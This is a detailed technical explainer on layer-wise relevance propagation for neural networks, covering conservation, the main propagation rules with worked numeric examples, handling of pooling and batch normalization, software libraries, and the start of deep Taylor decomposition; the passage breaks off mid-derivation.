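# Layer-wise relevance propagation: how relevance scores are passed backwards through neural networks and what they mean

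## What does layer-wise relevance propagation compute?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual outputs of a trained neural network. It takes the network's output for one input, such as the score for "cat" on a photograph, and divides that number among the neurons of the layer below. It then repeats the division layer by layer until every input feature has a share. For images, the features are pixels, and their shares form a heatmap. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, and researchers have since applied it to other kinds of models and data.

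It is hard to say whether the shares show what the model relied on, as they appear to. Part of the difficulty is that the definition determines much less than a heatmap suggests at first glance.

### Networks, scores and gradients

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values arriving from the layer below by learned weights, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero:

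$$a_k = \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation (the value) of neuron $j$ in the lower layer, $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $k$, and $b_k$ is the bias of neuron $k$. In a classifier, the last layer has one neuron per class, and each neuron's raw score is called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits of all classes into probabilities, but LRP usually explains the logit.

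Each step in this chain is simple, but the whole is complicated because the ReLU can set a neuron to zero for one image and leave it active for the next. A pixel's contribution therefore depends on the rest of the image.

An explanation can describe how a model works in general or why it made one particular decision. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, call these global and local explanation. A typical global method searches for the input that maximizes a class score, which yields a prototype of the class. The prototype does little to explain why one particular scan, close to the decision boundary, was classified as "healthy". LRP is a local method that produces one set of scores for one output on one input. A general claim about the model requires many such sets.

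The most familiar local quantity is the gradient, the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each input feature. Each derivative is the rate at which the output would change if that feature changed slightly. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the gradient explains changes in the output but not its value. For a car detector, it shows what would make the image more or less like a car, but the user probably wanted to know what makes it a car.

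The second question is easy to answer for a linear model. For example, $f = 3x_1 - 2x_2$ outputs 1 at the point $(1, 1)$. The first feature contributes $3 \times 1 = 3$ and the second contributes $-2 \times 1 = -2$, which add up to the output. These contributions equal the gradient only because both inputs are 1. At $(10, 0.1)$ the gradient is still $(3, -2)$, but the contributions are 30 and −0.2. A contribution combines the output's sensitivity to a feature with the feature's value. It also predicts how the output changes when the feature is set to zero. Setting $x_2$ to zero at $(1, 1)$ should raise the output by 2, and it does, from 1 to 3.

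### The 2015 definition

Bach and colleagues wanted a sum of the same kind for non-linear classifiers, one score $R_d$ per pixel, with the scores adding up to the output at least approximately. A positive score was to mean evidence for the class and a negative score evidence against it. To get there they gave a relevance to the hidden neurons as well. The relevance of the output neuron is the output itself. Every neuron $k$ then sends a message $R_{i \leftarrow k}$ to each neuron $i$ that feeds it, against the direction in which the network computes. The messages that a neuron sends must add up to its own relevance, and the relevance of a neuron in the lower layer is the sum of the messages it receives:

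$$\sum_i R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \qquad\qquad R_i = \sum_k R_{i \leftarrow k}$$

Adding up all messages between two layers by sender gives the total of the upper layer, and adding them up by receiver gives the total of the lower one. The two totals are therefore equal. Repeated from the top of the network to the bottom, this yields the conservation equation:

$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_k R_k = \sum_i R_i = \dots = \sum_d R_d$$

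Montavon and colleagues compare layer-wise relevance propagation to an electrical circuit, where the current flowing into each node also flows out, so the total is the same at both ends.

The two conditions fully define LRP. Bach and colleagues stress that these are "a set of constraints that the solution should satisfy", not an algorithm or an optimisation problem with a single best answer. Very different scores can satisfy them, as a counterexample from the same paper shows when applied to the linear model above. Dividing the output of 1 in proportion to the absolute size of the two contributions, 3 and 2, gives scores of $(0.6, 0.4)$. Dividing it by signed contribution gives $(3, -2)$. Both pairs add up to 1, so both conserve relevance and count as LRP. But only the second pair shows that $x_2$ counts against the output, which would triple if $x_2$ were removed. The first pair presents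 $x_2$ as mild support.

So showing that a heatmap's scores sum to the logit is weak evidence that the heatmap is meaningful. Bach and colleagues say that a decomposition can conserve the total without being meaningful. They mention a possible further constraint, which applies where a neuron's relevance and summed input are both positive. A lower neuron that contributed more to that input should then receive no less relevance than one that contributed less. This would constrain the order of the shares but not determine their sizes.

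### A small network worked through

To illustrate the definition, Bach and colleagues send relevance down in the same proportions in which the activations came up:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k$$

Later authors call this formula LRP-0, and most propagation rules used in practice modify it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an overview of such methods, explains that "more activated neurons receive a larger share" of the relevance and that more relevance flows through stronger connections.

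Consider a network with two inputs, both equal to 1, two hidden ReLU neurons and no biases. Neuron A computes $\max(0, 2x_1 + x_2) = 3$, neuron B computes $\max(0, -x_1 + 3x_2) = 2$, and the output is $2A - B = 4$. The output layer is linear, so A receives a relevance of 6 and B a relevance of −2. The formula then produces these messages:

| | to $x_1$ | to $x_2$ | Relevance of the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
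| from A | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| from B | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| Relevance of the input | 5 | −1 | 4 |

Each row sums to the relevance of a hidden neuron, each column sums to the relevance of an input, and both sets of totals sum to the output. The entry from B to $x_1$ is positive (+1) because $x_1$ lowers B and B lowers the output, so $x_1$ raises the output by this route. Relevance passes unchanged through activation functions such as the ReLU, as *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) explains. However, a neuron with zero activation receives no relevance, because the formula multiplies every message sent to a neuron by that neuron's activation.

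We can repeat the check from the linear model. Setting $x_1$ to zero takes the output from 4 to −1, a fall of 5, which matches its relevance. By the same reasoning, setting $x_2$ to zero should raise the output by 1, but the output stays at 4. Without $x_2$, neuron A drops to 2 and the sum inside B becomes negative, so the ReLU sets B to zero. The relevance of −1 described the network with both inputs present, when B was still active. Conservation holds exactly in this example, so checking it would not reveal that the scores have stopped predicting the effect of removing an input.

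In real networks, conservation is only approximate. If a neuron's sum is 4 and its bias supplied 1 of that, the formula passes three quarters of the relevance to the neurons below and the bias absorbs the rest. Some rules also add a small stabilising term to keep the denominator away from zero, and that term absorbs relevance too. *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (2019), which adapts LRP to a type of recurrent network, describes conservation across the network as exact except for these two losses. Conservation has still remained a design principle. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024), which extends the method to a widely used family of image networks, takes it as its starting point.

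### Origin and first experiments

The 2015 paper came from the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute and the Technische Universität Berlin, with co-authors at the Charité hospital in Berlin, Korea University and the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The idea of dividing a prediction into shares and passing them backwards was slightly older. Montavon and colleagues credit Landecker and colleagues with proposing it for hierarchical networks, and *RUDDER* (2018), a paper on assigning credit for delayed rewards, calls LRP an extension of an earlier "contribution-propagation algorithm".

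Bach and colleagues originally developed layer-wise relevance propagation for both neural networks and Bag of Words classifiers, which were then still popular in image recognition. A Bag of Words classifier describes an image by how its small patches match a fixed vocabulary of visual patterns, then passes the resulting vector to a kernel method such as a support vector machine. Bach and colleagues divided the classifier's score first among the entries of the vector, then among the patches, and finally divided each patch's share equally among the pixels it covers. The definition is so general partly because it had to fit any model that computes in stages, including stages without a derivative.

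One of the first tests used artificial pictures, for which it was known what the classifier had learned to look for. A Bag of Words model was trained to tell image tiles containing a polygon from tiles with circles or nothing, using labels that did not mark where the shapes lay. In the published test picture, pixels near polygons received positive scores, pixels near circles weakly negative ones, and the empty background scores close to zero. The results on photographs from the Pascal VOC 2009 challenge were less clear but perhaps more informative. Blue sky seemed to count towards "airplane", and wood and plaster with a fur-like texture counted towards "cat".

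The neural network experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The larger networks had three hidden layers of 1,296 neurons and reached 99.2% accuracy after a million training steps. The most interesting scores were on blank areas of the image. For a handwritten 4, the empty space at the top of the digit was strong evidence for "4" and evidence against "9", since a 9 would have a stroke there closing the loop. Networks with ReLU and networks with another activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, gave similar heatmaps. A network trained for only 10,000 steps, with about 97.0% accuracy, spread its relevance over larger areas.

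The blank pixels could carry this evidence partly because the images had been rescaled so that white was −1 and black was 1, with the stated aim of favouring evidence on both. If white had been 0, the formula above would have given every blank pixel a relevance of zero, whatever the network had learned about empty space.

Finally, they applied LRP, without retraining, to a pretrained network from the Caffe software package that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge. A rooster's comb and parts of its feathers received high relevance scores, as did a tabby cat's fur and the road surface under the cat, which resembles the fur in colour and texture. A richly patterned wallpaper behind a table lamp received little relevance, which suggests that the method does not merely trace edges. The heatmaps for two pictures of toilet paper, which had low class scores, highlighted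 nothing in particular.

These were a handful of pictures, judged mostly by eye. The paper concedes that it was unclear how else to evaluate a heatmap, and proposes as a starting point pixel flipping, which alters the highest-scoring pixels first and records how the output responds. It also leaves open whether anything justifies dividing relevance in proportion to weighted activations, and raises the concern that a procedure working one layer at a time might send some relevance into dead ends.

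### How to read a heatmap

A relevance score is in the same unit as the output it explains. If the logit is 12 and the scores of the pixels in one region sum to 3, that region receives a quarter of the total relevance. Scores can be summed over the three colour channels to give one score per pixel, or over pixels to give one score per region. Montavon and colleagues describe a study by Lapuschkin and others that summed relevance inside and outside the box around an object to measure how much a classifier relied on the object's surroundings.

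Most heatmaps show positive relevance in red and negative relevance in blue. Features marked in blue lowered the score being explained, so they still matter. Features that did not contribute have relevance near zero.

- Bach and colleagues divide all scores in a picture by the largest absolute value in it, so that they fall between −1 and 1. A class with hardly any evidence then produces colours as vivid as a class with a great deal. For comparisons across pictures they suggest one common maximum for the whole set.
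- Some plots discard the sign. A tutorial for Zennit, a software library for attribution methods, draws one heatmap (for SmoothGrad, a gradient method) from absolute values, and on such a plot strong evidence against a class looks exactly like strong evidence for it.
- The absence of blue may be a product of the propagation rule. The z⁺ rule passes relevance only along positive contributions, and for a positive logit it cannot yield a negative pixel. Bach and colleagues put the mostly positive ImageNet heatmaps of one of their own variants down to the parameters they had chosen.

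The reader also has to know which class the heatmap explains, because the same pixels can have positive relevance for one class and negative relevance for another. Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* notes that one can compute a heatmap for any possible prediction, including classes that the model rejected. Samek and colleagues did this with a network that sorts faces into eight age groups. On a photograph of a bald man, baldness counted in favour of the groups aged 0 to 2 and over 60, but against the group aged 25 to 32.

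Relevance scores depend on which output is explained, even for the same class. Samek and colleagues show a picture with a passenger car and a locomotive. When they explain the logit for "passenger car", both vehicles receive positive relevance. When they explain the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of that class and the probability of all the others, the locomotive receives negative relevance. The locomotive raises the logit for "passenger car", but it is also evidence for the class "locomotive", which lowers the probability of "passenger car".

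## How is relevance divided between one layer and the layer below?

Conservation fixes how much relevance a neuron passes down, but a propagation rule has to settle the shares. The common rules mostly agree when all inputs push a neuron in the same direction. They disagree when some inputs raise the neuron and others lower it. A network with two inputs, $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$, and no biases is large enough to contain both cases:

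$$h_1 = \max(0, 3x_1 - x_2) = 1 \qquad h_2 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) = 3 \qquad f = 2h_1 + h_2 = 5$$

The output is the sum of $2h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 3$, so $h_1$ receives a relevance of 2 and $h_2$ a relevance of 3. The next step divides each of these relevances between the inputs. Both inputs raise $h_2$, one by 1 and the other by 2. They affect $h_1$ in opposite directions, with $x_1$ contributing 3 and $x_2$ contributing −2, so $h_1 = 1$.

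### LRP-0 and the share of the biases

With the bias $b_k$ written out, the proportional rule LRP-0 is

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk} + b_k} \, R_k$$

From $h_1$, $x_1$ receives $\frac{3}{1} \times 2 = 6$ and $x_2$ receives $\frac{-2}{1} \times 2 = -4$. From $h_2$, they receive 1 and 2, so their totals are 7 and −2.

Neuron $h_1$ had a relevance of only 2, yet it passed back messages of 6 and −4. Messages can be this large when the contributions to a neuron nearly cancel, and Bach and colleagues point out that they can grow without limit as the denominator approaches zero. Samek, Arras and colleagues write in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that LRP-0 also closely follows the network's gradient, which in deep networks can be so erratic (the "shattered gradients" problem) that the heatmap becomes noisy. They would keep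 LRP-0 for simple functions, such as the very top layers of an image classifier.

A bias absorbs part of the relevance. Suppose $h_1$ had a bias of 1. Its value would be 2, the output would be 7, and $h_1$ would receive a relevance of 4. The inputs would still get 6 and −4 from $h_1$, and the bias would get the remaining 2. The total input scores would stay at 7 and −2, which add up to 5 rather than 7. With a bias of −0.5, the bias would get a relevance of −1, and the input scores would still add up to 5, which is more than the output of 4.

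There are several ways to deal with the difference. The chapter by Samek and colleagues treats the bias as an extra neuron whose activation is always 1, so that its relevance still counts towards the total. Bach and colleagues suggest distributing the bias's relevance among the inputs afterwards. If each input gets half of the 2, the scores become 8 and −1. According to Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers*, the library can also set biases to zero while it computes relevance. The 4 at $h_1$ is then divided only between the contributions of 3 and −2, and the final scores are 13 and −6. Both pairs add up to the output of 7, so both conserve relevance exactly, even though the scores are very different.

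### LRP-ε

LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum $z_k$ that is already there (bias included):

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{z_k + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(z_k)} \, R_k$$

ε takes the sign of the sum because adding a positive ε to a negative sum could bring the denominator closer to zero. With ε = 1 in the lower layer of the example, the denominator rises from 1 to 2 at $h_1$ and from 3 to 4 at $h_2$. The inputs receive 3 and −2 from $h_1$, and 0.75 and 1.5 from $h_2$, for totals of 3.75 and −0.5. These sum to 3.25, so the stabiliser has absorbed 1.75 of the original 5.

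Unlike the share of a bias, the relevance absorbed by ε is not assigned to anything. The loss is also uneven, with $h_1$ losing half of its relevance and $h_2$ a quarter. In general, a neuron with a positive sum $z$ loses the fraction $\varepsilon / (z + \varepsilon)$, which is largest where the activation is weak or the contributions nearly cancel. A larger ε is meant to thin out the heatmap by removing the relevance of neurons with little net input, but this violates conservation. Bach and colleagues note that a very large ε absorbs all the relevance.

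A very small ε only prevents division by zero. Julia-XAI's *LRP Rule Overview*, the documentation of a package for the Julia programming language, gives a default of $10^{-6}$, at which the example's scores would be practically the same as those of LRP-0. Zennit uses separate names for the two purposes, with a "stabilizer" in every rule and an "epsilon" only in LRP-ε.

The same ε can be large in one network and negligible in another. If we multiply all weights in the lower layer of the example by 100 and divide the output weights by 100, the network computes the same function, but the sums at the hidden neurons become 100 and 300, and ε = 1 absorbs about 0.03 instead of 1.75.

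### LRP-γ, LRP-αβ and the z⁺ rule

The remaining rules for hidden layers give positive contributions more weight than negative ones, or treat the two separately. LRP-γ keeps the proportional formula but enlarges every positive weight (and positive bias) by a factor of $1 + \gamma$:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i \,(w_{ik} + \gamma w_{ik}^+)}{\sum_h a_h \,(w_{hk} + \gamma w_{hk}^+) + b_k + \gamma b_k^+} \, R_k \qquad w^+ = \max(0, w)$$

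The larger weights are used only to compute relevance, so the prediction stays the same. With γ = 1, the contributions to $h_1$ become 6 and −2, and the inputs receive relevance scores of 3 and −1 from $h_1$. Both contributions to $h_2$ double, so their shares do not change. The inputs' total relevance scores are 4 and 1, which means $x_2$ now counts as evidence for the output instead of against it.

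*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) describes γ as a filter against noisy attributions and gives Zennit's default as 0.25. At that value, the example's scores are about 5.29 and −0.29. The score of $x_2$ reaches zero at γ = 1/3 and is positive for any larger value.

As γ grows towards infinity, the rule approaches the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative weights altogether:

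$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}^+}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}^+} \, R_k$$

All of the relevance at $h_1$ now goes to $x_1$, and the totals are 3 and 2. The rule has no parameter to tune and avoids the large opposite messages of LRP-0, since every share lies between 0 and 1, but the heatmap no longer shows that $x_2$ lowered $h_1$. Implementations differ in how they treat biases. The formula above, from Montavon and colleagues, omits them, while in the chapter by Samek and colleagues a positive bias receives a share of the relevance.

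LRP-αβ keeps the negative contributions but divides relevance among them separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \left( \alpha \, \frac{(a_i w_{ik})^+}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hk})^+} - \beta \, \frac{(a_i w_{ik})^-}{\sum_h (a_h w_{hk})^-} \right) R_k \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1, \;\; \beta \ge 0$$

Here $(\cdot)^-$ keeps negative values and replaces positive ones with zero. With α = 1 and β = 0, this is the z⁺ rule, as long as the activations are not negative. The usual alternative is α = 2 and β = 1, which Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, recommend for its sharp heatmaps and for showing contradicting evidence. Montavon and colleagues report that this setting worked well on CaffeNet, an image classifier, but that α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. Bach and colleagues (2015) require α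 + β = 1, so their β = −1 corresponds to β = 1 here.

The condition α − β = 1 guarantees conservation only where a neuron has contributions of both signs. With α = 2 and β = 1, $h_1$ sends 4 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$, which adds up to its relevance of 2. At $h_2$, the positive part of the rule assigns 2 to $x_1$ and 4 to $x_2$, twice the neuron's relevance of 3. The negative part should subtract 3, but $h_2$ has no negative contributions, so nothing is subtracted. The scores become 6 and 2, and their sum of 8 exceeds the output by 3.

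A stabiliser would prevent the second fraction from dividing zero by zero, but the surplus would remain. Software can handle this case by switching to α = 1 and β = 0 for any neuron without negative contributions, which gives scores of 5 and 0. The formula in Julia-XAI's documentation, which has defaults of α = 2 and β = 1, doesn't include this exception.

LRP-γ also depends on the activations being zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. If an activation is negative, a positive weight makes a negative contribution, and γ amplifies it even though it is meant to favour positive contributions. Julia-XAI therefore has a generalised version for the leaky ReLU, which lets a small part of negative sums through.

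### Rules for the input layer

The lowest layer often has its own rule, for two reasons. Input features can be negative even when all hidden activations are positive, for example when black pixels are rescaled to −1. The rules above also give no relevance to pixels with the value zero, a problem that rescaling avoided for the MNIST digits.

For pixels, the usual choice is the $z^B$ rule, which uses the lowest and highest values that a pixel can take, $l_i$ and $u_i$:

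$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{x_i w_{ik} - l_i w_{ik}^+ - u_i w_{ik}^-}{\sum_h \left( x_h w_{hk} - l_h w_{hk}^+ - u_h w_{hk}^- \right)} \, R_k \qquad w^- = \min(0, w)$$

For a positive weight, the numerator equals the weight times the pixel's distance from its lower bound. For a negative weight, it equals the size of the weight times the pixel's distance from its upper bound. A pixel's relevance therefore depends on how far its contribution to the neuron's input exceeds the lowest contribution it could have made. A black pixel can now count in favour of a class if the neuron above it responds to darkness.

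Suppose both inputs of the example can lie between 0 and 4. At $h_1$, $x_2$ has a weight of −1 and lies 2 below its upper bound, so it contributes 2, compared with 3 from $x_1$. The final scores are 2.2 for $x_1$ and 2.8 for $x_2$. If the upper bound were 2 instead, $x_2$ would already have the value that lowers $h_1$ the most, and the scores would be 3 and 2. Which input scores higher therefore depends on the bounds, so a user who normalises the images must normalise the bounds in the same way.

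For inputs without natural bounds, the $w^2$ rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, $w_{ik}^2 / \sum_h w_{hk}^2$, which gives scores of 3.3 and 1.7 here. The flat rule gives every input of a neuron the same share, so both scores are 2.5. Neither rule uses the input values when dividing a neuron's relevance. The flat rule doesn't use the weights either, so it shows only which areas of the image feed the relevant neurons. The chapter by Samek and colleagues recommends it for that purpose or for coarsening a heatmap.

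### The same network under every rule

All rows of the table start from the hidden relevances 2 and 3 and differ only in the rule for the lower layer.

| Rule in the lower layer | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 7 | −2 | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 3.75 | −0.5 | 3.25 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | 5.29 | −0.29 | 5 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| z⁺ | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
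| the same, with $h_2$ handled separately | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| $z^B$, inputs between 0 and 4 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 5 |
| $w^2$ | 3.3 | 1.7 | 5 |
| flat | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

Whether $x_2$ receives positive or negative relevance depends on the rule. It reduces the output by lowering $h_1$ and increases it by raising $h_2$, and the rules weight these two effects differently. Removing inputs does not settle which rule is right, because no row in the table matches both of the resulting changes. Setting $x_2$ to zero raises the output from 5 to 7, which matches the −2 of LRP-0 and contradicts the +2 of the z⁺ rule. Setting $x_1$ to zero switches off $h_1$ and lowers the output from 5 to 2. This fall of 3 matches the z⁺ score and is much less than the 7 of LRP-0.

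A red or blue pixel in a published heatmap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the rule and its parameters, especially in weakly coloured areas, where a modest change in γ may reverse the sign of the relevance.

### Four steps of computation

It might seem that a program has to compute a message for every connection in the network. Montavon and colleagues give a shorter procedure that handles a whole layer at once. For LRP-γ with γ = 1 in the lower layer of the example, it runs as follows:

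1. Forward pass. Change the weights as the rule requires and apply the layer to the stored activations. The weights into $h_1$ become 6 and −1, those into $h_2$ become 2 and 2, and the sums are $z = (4, 6)$.
2. Division. Divide each neuron's relevance by its sum: $s = (2/4, \; 3/6) = (0.5, \; 0.5)$.
3. Backward pass. Send these quotients back through the changed weights. The first input gets $6 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 4$ and the second gets $-1 \times 0.5 + 2 \times 0.5 = 0.5$.
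4. Multiplication. Multiply by the activations, 1 and 2. The relevances are 4 and 1.

LRP-0 and the z⁺ rule differ from this only in the weights, and LRP-ε also adds its constant before the division. LRP-αβ needs separate sums for positive and negative contributions.

The third step is the operation that deep learning software already performs when it computes gradients. Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation* explains that automatic differentiation can perform this step without writing the layer out as a matrix. For a convolutional layer, that matrix would be enormous and mostly zeros, because each neuron receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, and it would repeat the same weights for every position. For some layers, such as max-pooling, the matrix also changes with the input.

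An explanation therefore takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass, according to *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. In their chapter, Samek and colleagues mention hundreds of explanations per second on a graphics processor.

### Pooling, residual connections and batch normalization

Image networks also contain pooling layers, which merge neighbouring values to shrink the image. Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal positive weights, so the ordinary rules apply to it. Max-pooling passes on only the largest value, and Bach and colleagues give all the relevance to that value, a rule known as winner-take-all. Montavon and colleagues prefer to divide the relevance in proportion to the activations. If a pooling neuron with a relevance of 3 took the larger of $h_1 = 1$ and $h_2 = 3$, winner-take-all would give all 3 to $h_2$, while proportional division would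 give 0.75 to $h_1$ and 2.25 to $h_2$. Proportional division avoids sudden jumps in relevance. Under winner-take-all, when two values in a pool are almost equal, a tiny change in the image can reverse which is larger and move all the relevance from one to the other. Winner-take-all is still common in practice, partly because the gradient of a max-pooling layer already goes only to the largest value, so Zennit can leave it unchanged.

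A residual connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output, so relevance arriving at the sum must be divided between the block and the shortcut that carries the input past it. In many programs this addition is only a plus sign in the code, so there is no layer to which a user could assign a rule. For ResNets, which are built on such connections, Zennit replaces the plus sign with an explicit sum layer and divides relevance according to what each path contributed. If the block contributed 3 and the shortcut 1, the block would get three quarters of the relevance. If they contributed 3 and −2, the shares would be 300% and −200%, the same situation as at $h_1$ under LRP-0.

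Batch normalization is harder to handle. In a trained network it subtracts a fixed mean from each neuron's sum, divides by a fixed standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift, which together amount to multiplying by one constant and adding another. Early work treated such normalization layers inconsistently. Bach and colleagues ignored them when passing relevance down, while others approximated them. The usual solution now is to merge the normalization into the neighbouring linear layer. If the linear layer computes $w \cdot x + b$ and the normalization turns $z$ into $sz + t$, a single linear layer with weights $sw$ and bias $sb + t$ computes the same result.

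Suppose that, in the example, a linear layer computes $3x_1 - x_2 + 4 = 5$ and batch normalization then subtracts 4 to give $3x_1 - x_2 = 1$. If the two stages are merged into one layer, the bias is zero and the z⁺ rule passes all of $h_1$'s relevance of 2 to $x_1$. If the rule is applied to each stage separately and positive biases take a share, the bias of 4 takes four sevenths of the relevance and $x_1$ receives only 0.86. The bias then receives more relevance than $x_1$, even though the next stage cancels it and it has no effect on the prediction.

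This dependence is Zennit's stated reason for merging layers. For some rules, two consecutive linear layers give different scores from the single layer that computes the same function, so LRP is not implementation invariant. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) calls the remedy canonization, which replaces the model with one that has the same output for every input but lacks the problematic components. Canonization removes arbitrary differences between two versions of a model if both reduce to the same form, but it does not prove that the merged form is the right one to explain.

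The difficulty of merging depends on the order of the layers. In VGG networks and ResNets, batch normalization directly follows a convolutional layer, and the formula above is enough. In DenseNets, another family of image networks, a ReLU stands between the normalization and the next linear layer, so the two linear steps don't simply combine into one. *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes merging the normalization with the closest convolutional or fully connected layer, whether before or after it. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which uses LRP to keep classifiers from relying on image backgrounds, applies the same idea to average pooling by converting it into an equivalent convolution.

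### Why different layers get different rules

Different layers can use different rules, as in the example, which used proportional division at the output and various rules below. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proposed such a combination, called a composite, for deep image classifiers. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) uses a common version, with LRP-ε near the output, LRP-γ in the middle and the $z^B$ rule near the input. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks for geoscience, describes another, with proportional division in the fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones. A variant of this composite adds the flat rule at the lowest layer.

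Near the output there is little network left above, so the function to be divided is still simple and the signs of contributions are fairly trustworthy. They are also worth keeping. Suppose the example network had a second class with the logit $4h_1 - h_2 = 1$. Proportional division gives $h_1$ a relevance of 4 and $h_2$ a relevance of −3. If the z⁺ rule is used in the layer below, it preserves the sign of the relevance it passes down, and the inputs receive 3 and −2. A composite with the z⁺ rule in its lower layers can therefore still produce blue pixels. If the z⁺ rule were used at the output as well, $h_2$ would receive nothing, the input scores would be 1 and 0, and all evidence against the class would be lost in the first step.

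Montavon and colleagues observed that LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons in fully connected layers, where every neuron is linked to every neuron in the layer below. They advise using few such layers in a network that one hopes to explain. LRP-ε partly counteracts the spread by removing the relevance of weakly contributing neurons.

In the convolutional layers, by contrast, many non-linear layers lie between the neuron and the output, and Samek and colleagues argue in their chapter that it is often impractical to determine whether an individual pixel helped or hurt. It is more realistic to assign relevance to a group of pixels, and favouring positive contributions does this by preventing neighbouring pixels from receiving large scores of opposite sign. This reasoning is plausible, but the choice gives up detail. If the network responds to a fine pattern of supporting and opposing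 pixels, LRP-γ and the z⁺ rule will blur it.

These recommendations come mostly from convolutional image classifiers. For text networks, *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* reports good results with LRP-ε and a small ε. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested uniform rules and composites on a model that answers questions about images, and applying the z⁺ rule throughout the network worked best. The chapter by Samek and colleagues suggests starting with this setting for any unfamiliar ReLU network, since it has no parameters to choose. Where a measure of explanation quality exists, the chapter recommends searching over rules and parameters for the best score, but the resulting heatmap is only as trustworthy as that measure.

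### Software

Few users program the rules themselves. Zennit, a library for the deep learning framework PyTorch, replaces each layer's gradient with the chosen rule, so that an ordinary gradient computation returns relevances. It includes ready-made composites, and *Software for Dataset-wide XAI* (2021) shows how to apply one to a standard image classifier and merge the classifier's batch normalization in a few lines of code. Merging temporarily changes the model's stored weights, so the documentation warns against saving the model in that state.

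Captum, a general interpretability library for PyTorch, also includes LRP and lets users choose a rule for each layer. It changes the weights according to these rules, then runs a normal forward and backward pass. Julia users can use RelevancePropagation.jl, which Julia-XAI documents. LXT specialises in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. LXT's _How does the Input*Gradient Framework work?_ describes how the library saves computation by rewriting the rules as modified gradients.

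Libraries differ in the relevance they assign to the output. Captum's *LRP* gives the model's output score as the initial relevance, as in the original definition. RelevancePropagation.jl sets the relevance of the chosen output neuron to 1, according to Julia-XAI. Under LRP-0, the example's scores would then be 1.4 and −0.4 instead of 7 and −2. The heatmap looks the same after rescaling, but the scores are now fractions of the output instead of amounts in logit units. If the logit is negative, the signs also flip. For example, if contributions of 1 and −6 make up a logit of −5, the scores are 1 and −6 when starting from the logit but −0.2 and 1.2 when starting from 1, so the feature that raised the logit appears in blue.

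## Is there a theory behind the rules?

Conservation doesn't determine the propagation rule, and on the small network above, different rules even gave $x_2$ relevance scores with different signs. A theory could derive a rule from a more basic principle. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) made the best-known attempt in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*. All five authors had also worked on the original LRP paper, and they conceded that its choice of rules was mainly heuristic. They proposed deriving the rules from the Taylor expansion, a standard way of approximating a function near a chosen point.

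### Taylor expansion and root points

The first-order Taylor expansion of the output $f$ around a point $\tilde{x}$ is

$$f(x) = f(\tilde{x}) + \sum_p \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\Big|_{\tilde{x}} (x_p - \tilde{x}_p) + \text{remainder}$$

If $f(\tilde{x}) = 0$, the first term disappears and the output becomes a sum with one term per pixel, which can serve as that pixel's relevance score, plus a remainder that involves several pixels at once. Montavon and colleagues call such an $\tilde{x}$ a root point. In their illustration, $f$ detects buildings and the root point is the same photograph with the building blurred out. The difference $x - \tilde{x}$ then contains only the building, so the trees and sky around it receive no relevance. A good root point removes the object and changes as little else as possible, so Montavon and colleagues look for the one nearest to $x$.

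A whole network is hard to expand in a Taylor series. The search for the nearest root is slow and may fail, and the remainder can be large. In a test on handwritten digits, the expansion lost a large fraction of the relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore expands one neuron at a time, which makes the root easy to find.

### Deriving the z⁺ rule for one neuron

Take a ReLU neuron $k$ with inputs $a_i$, and suppose that its relevance equals its activation:

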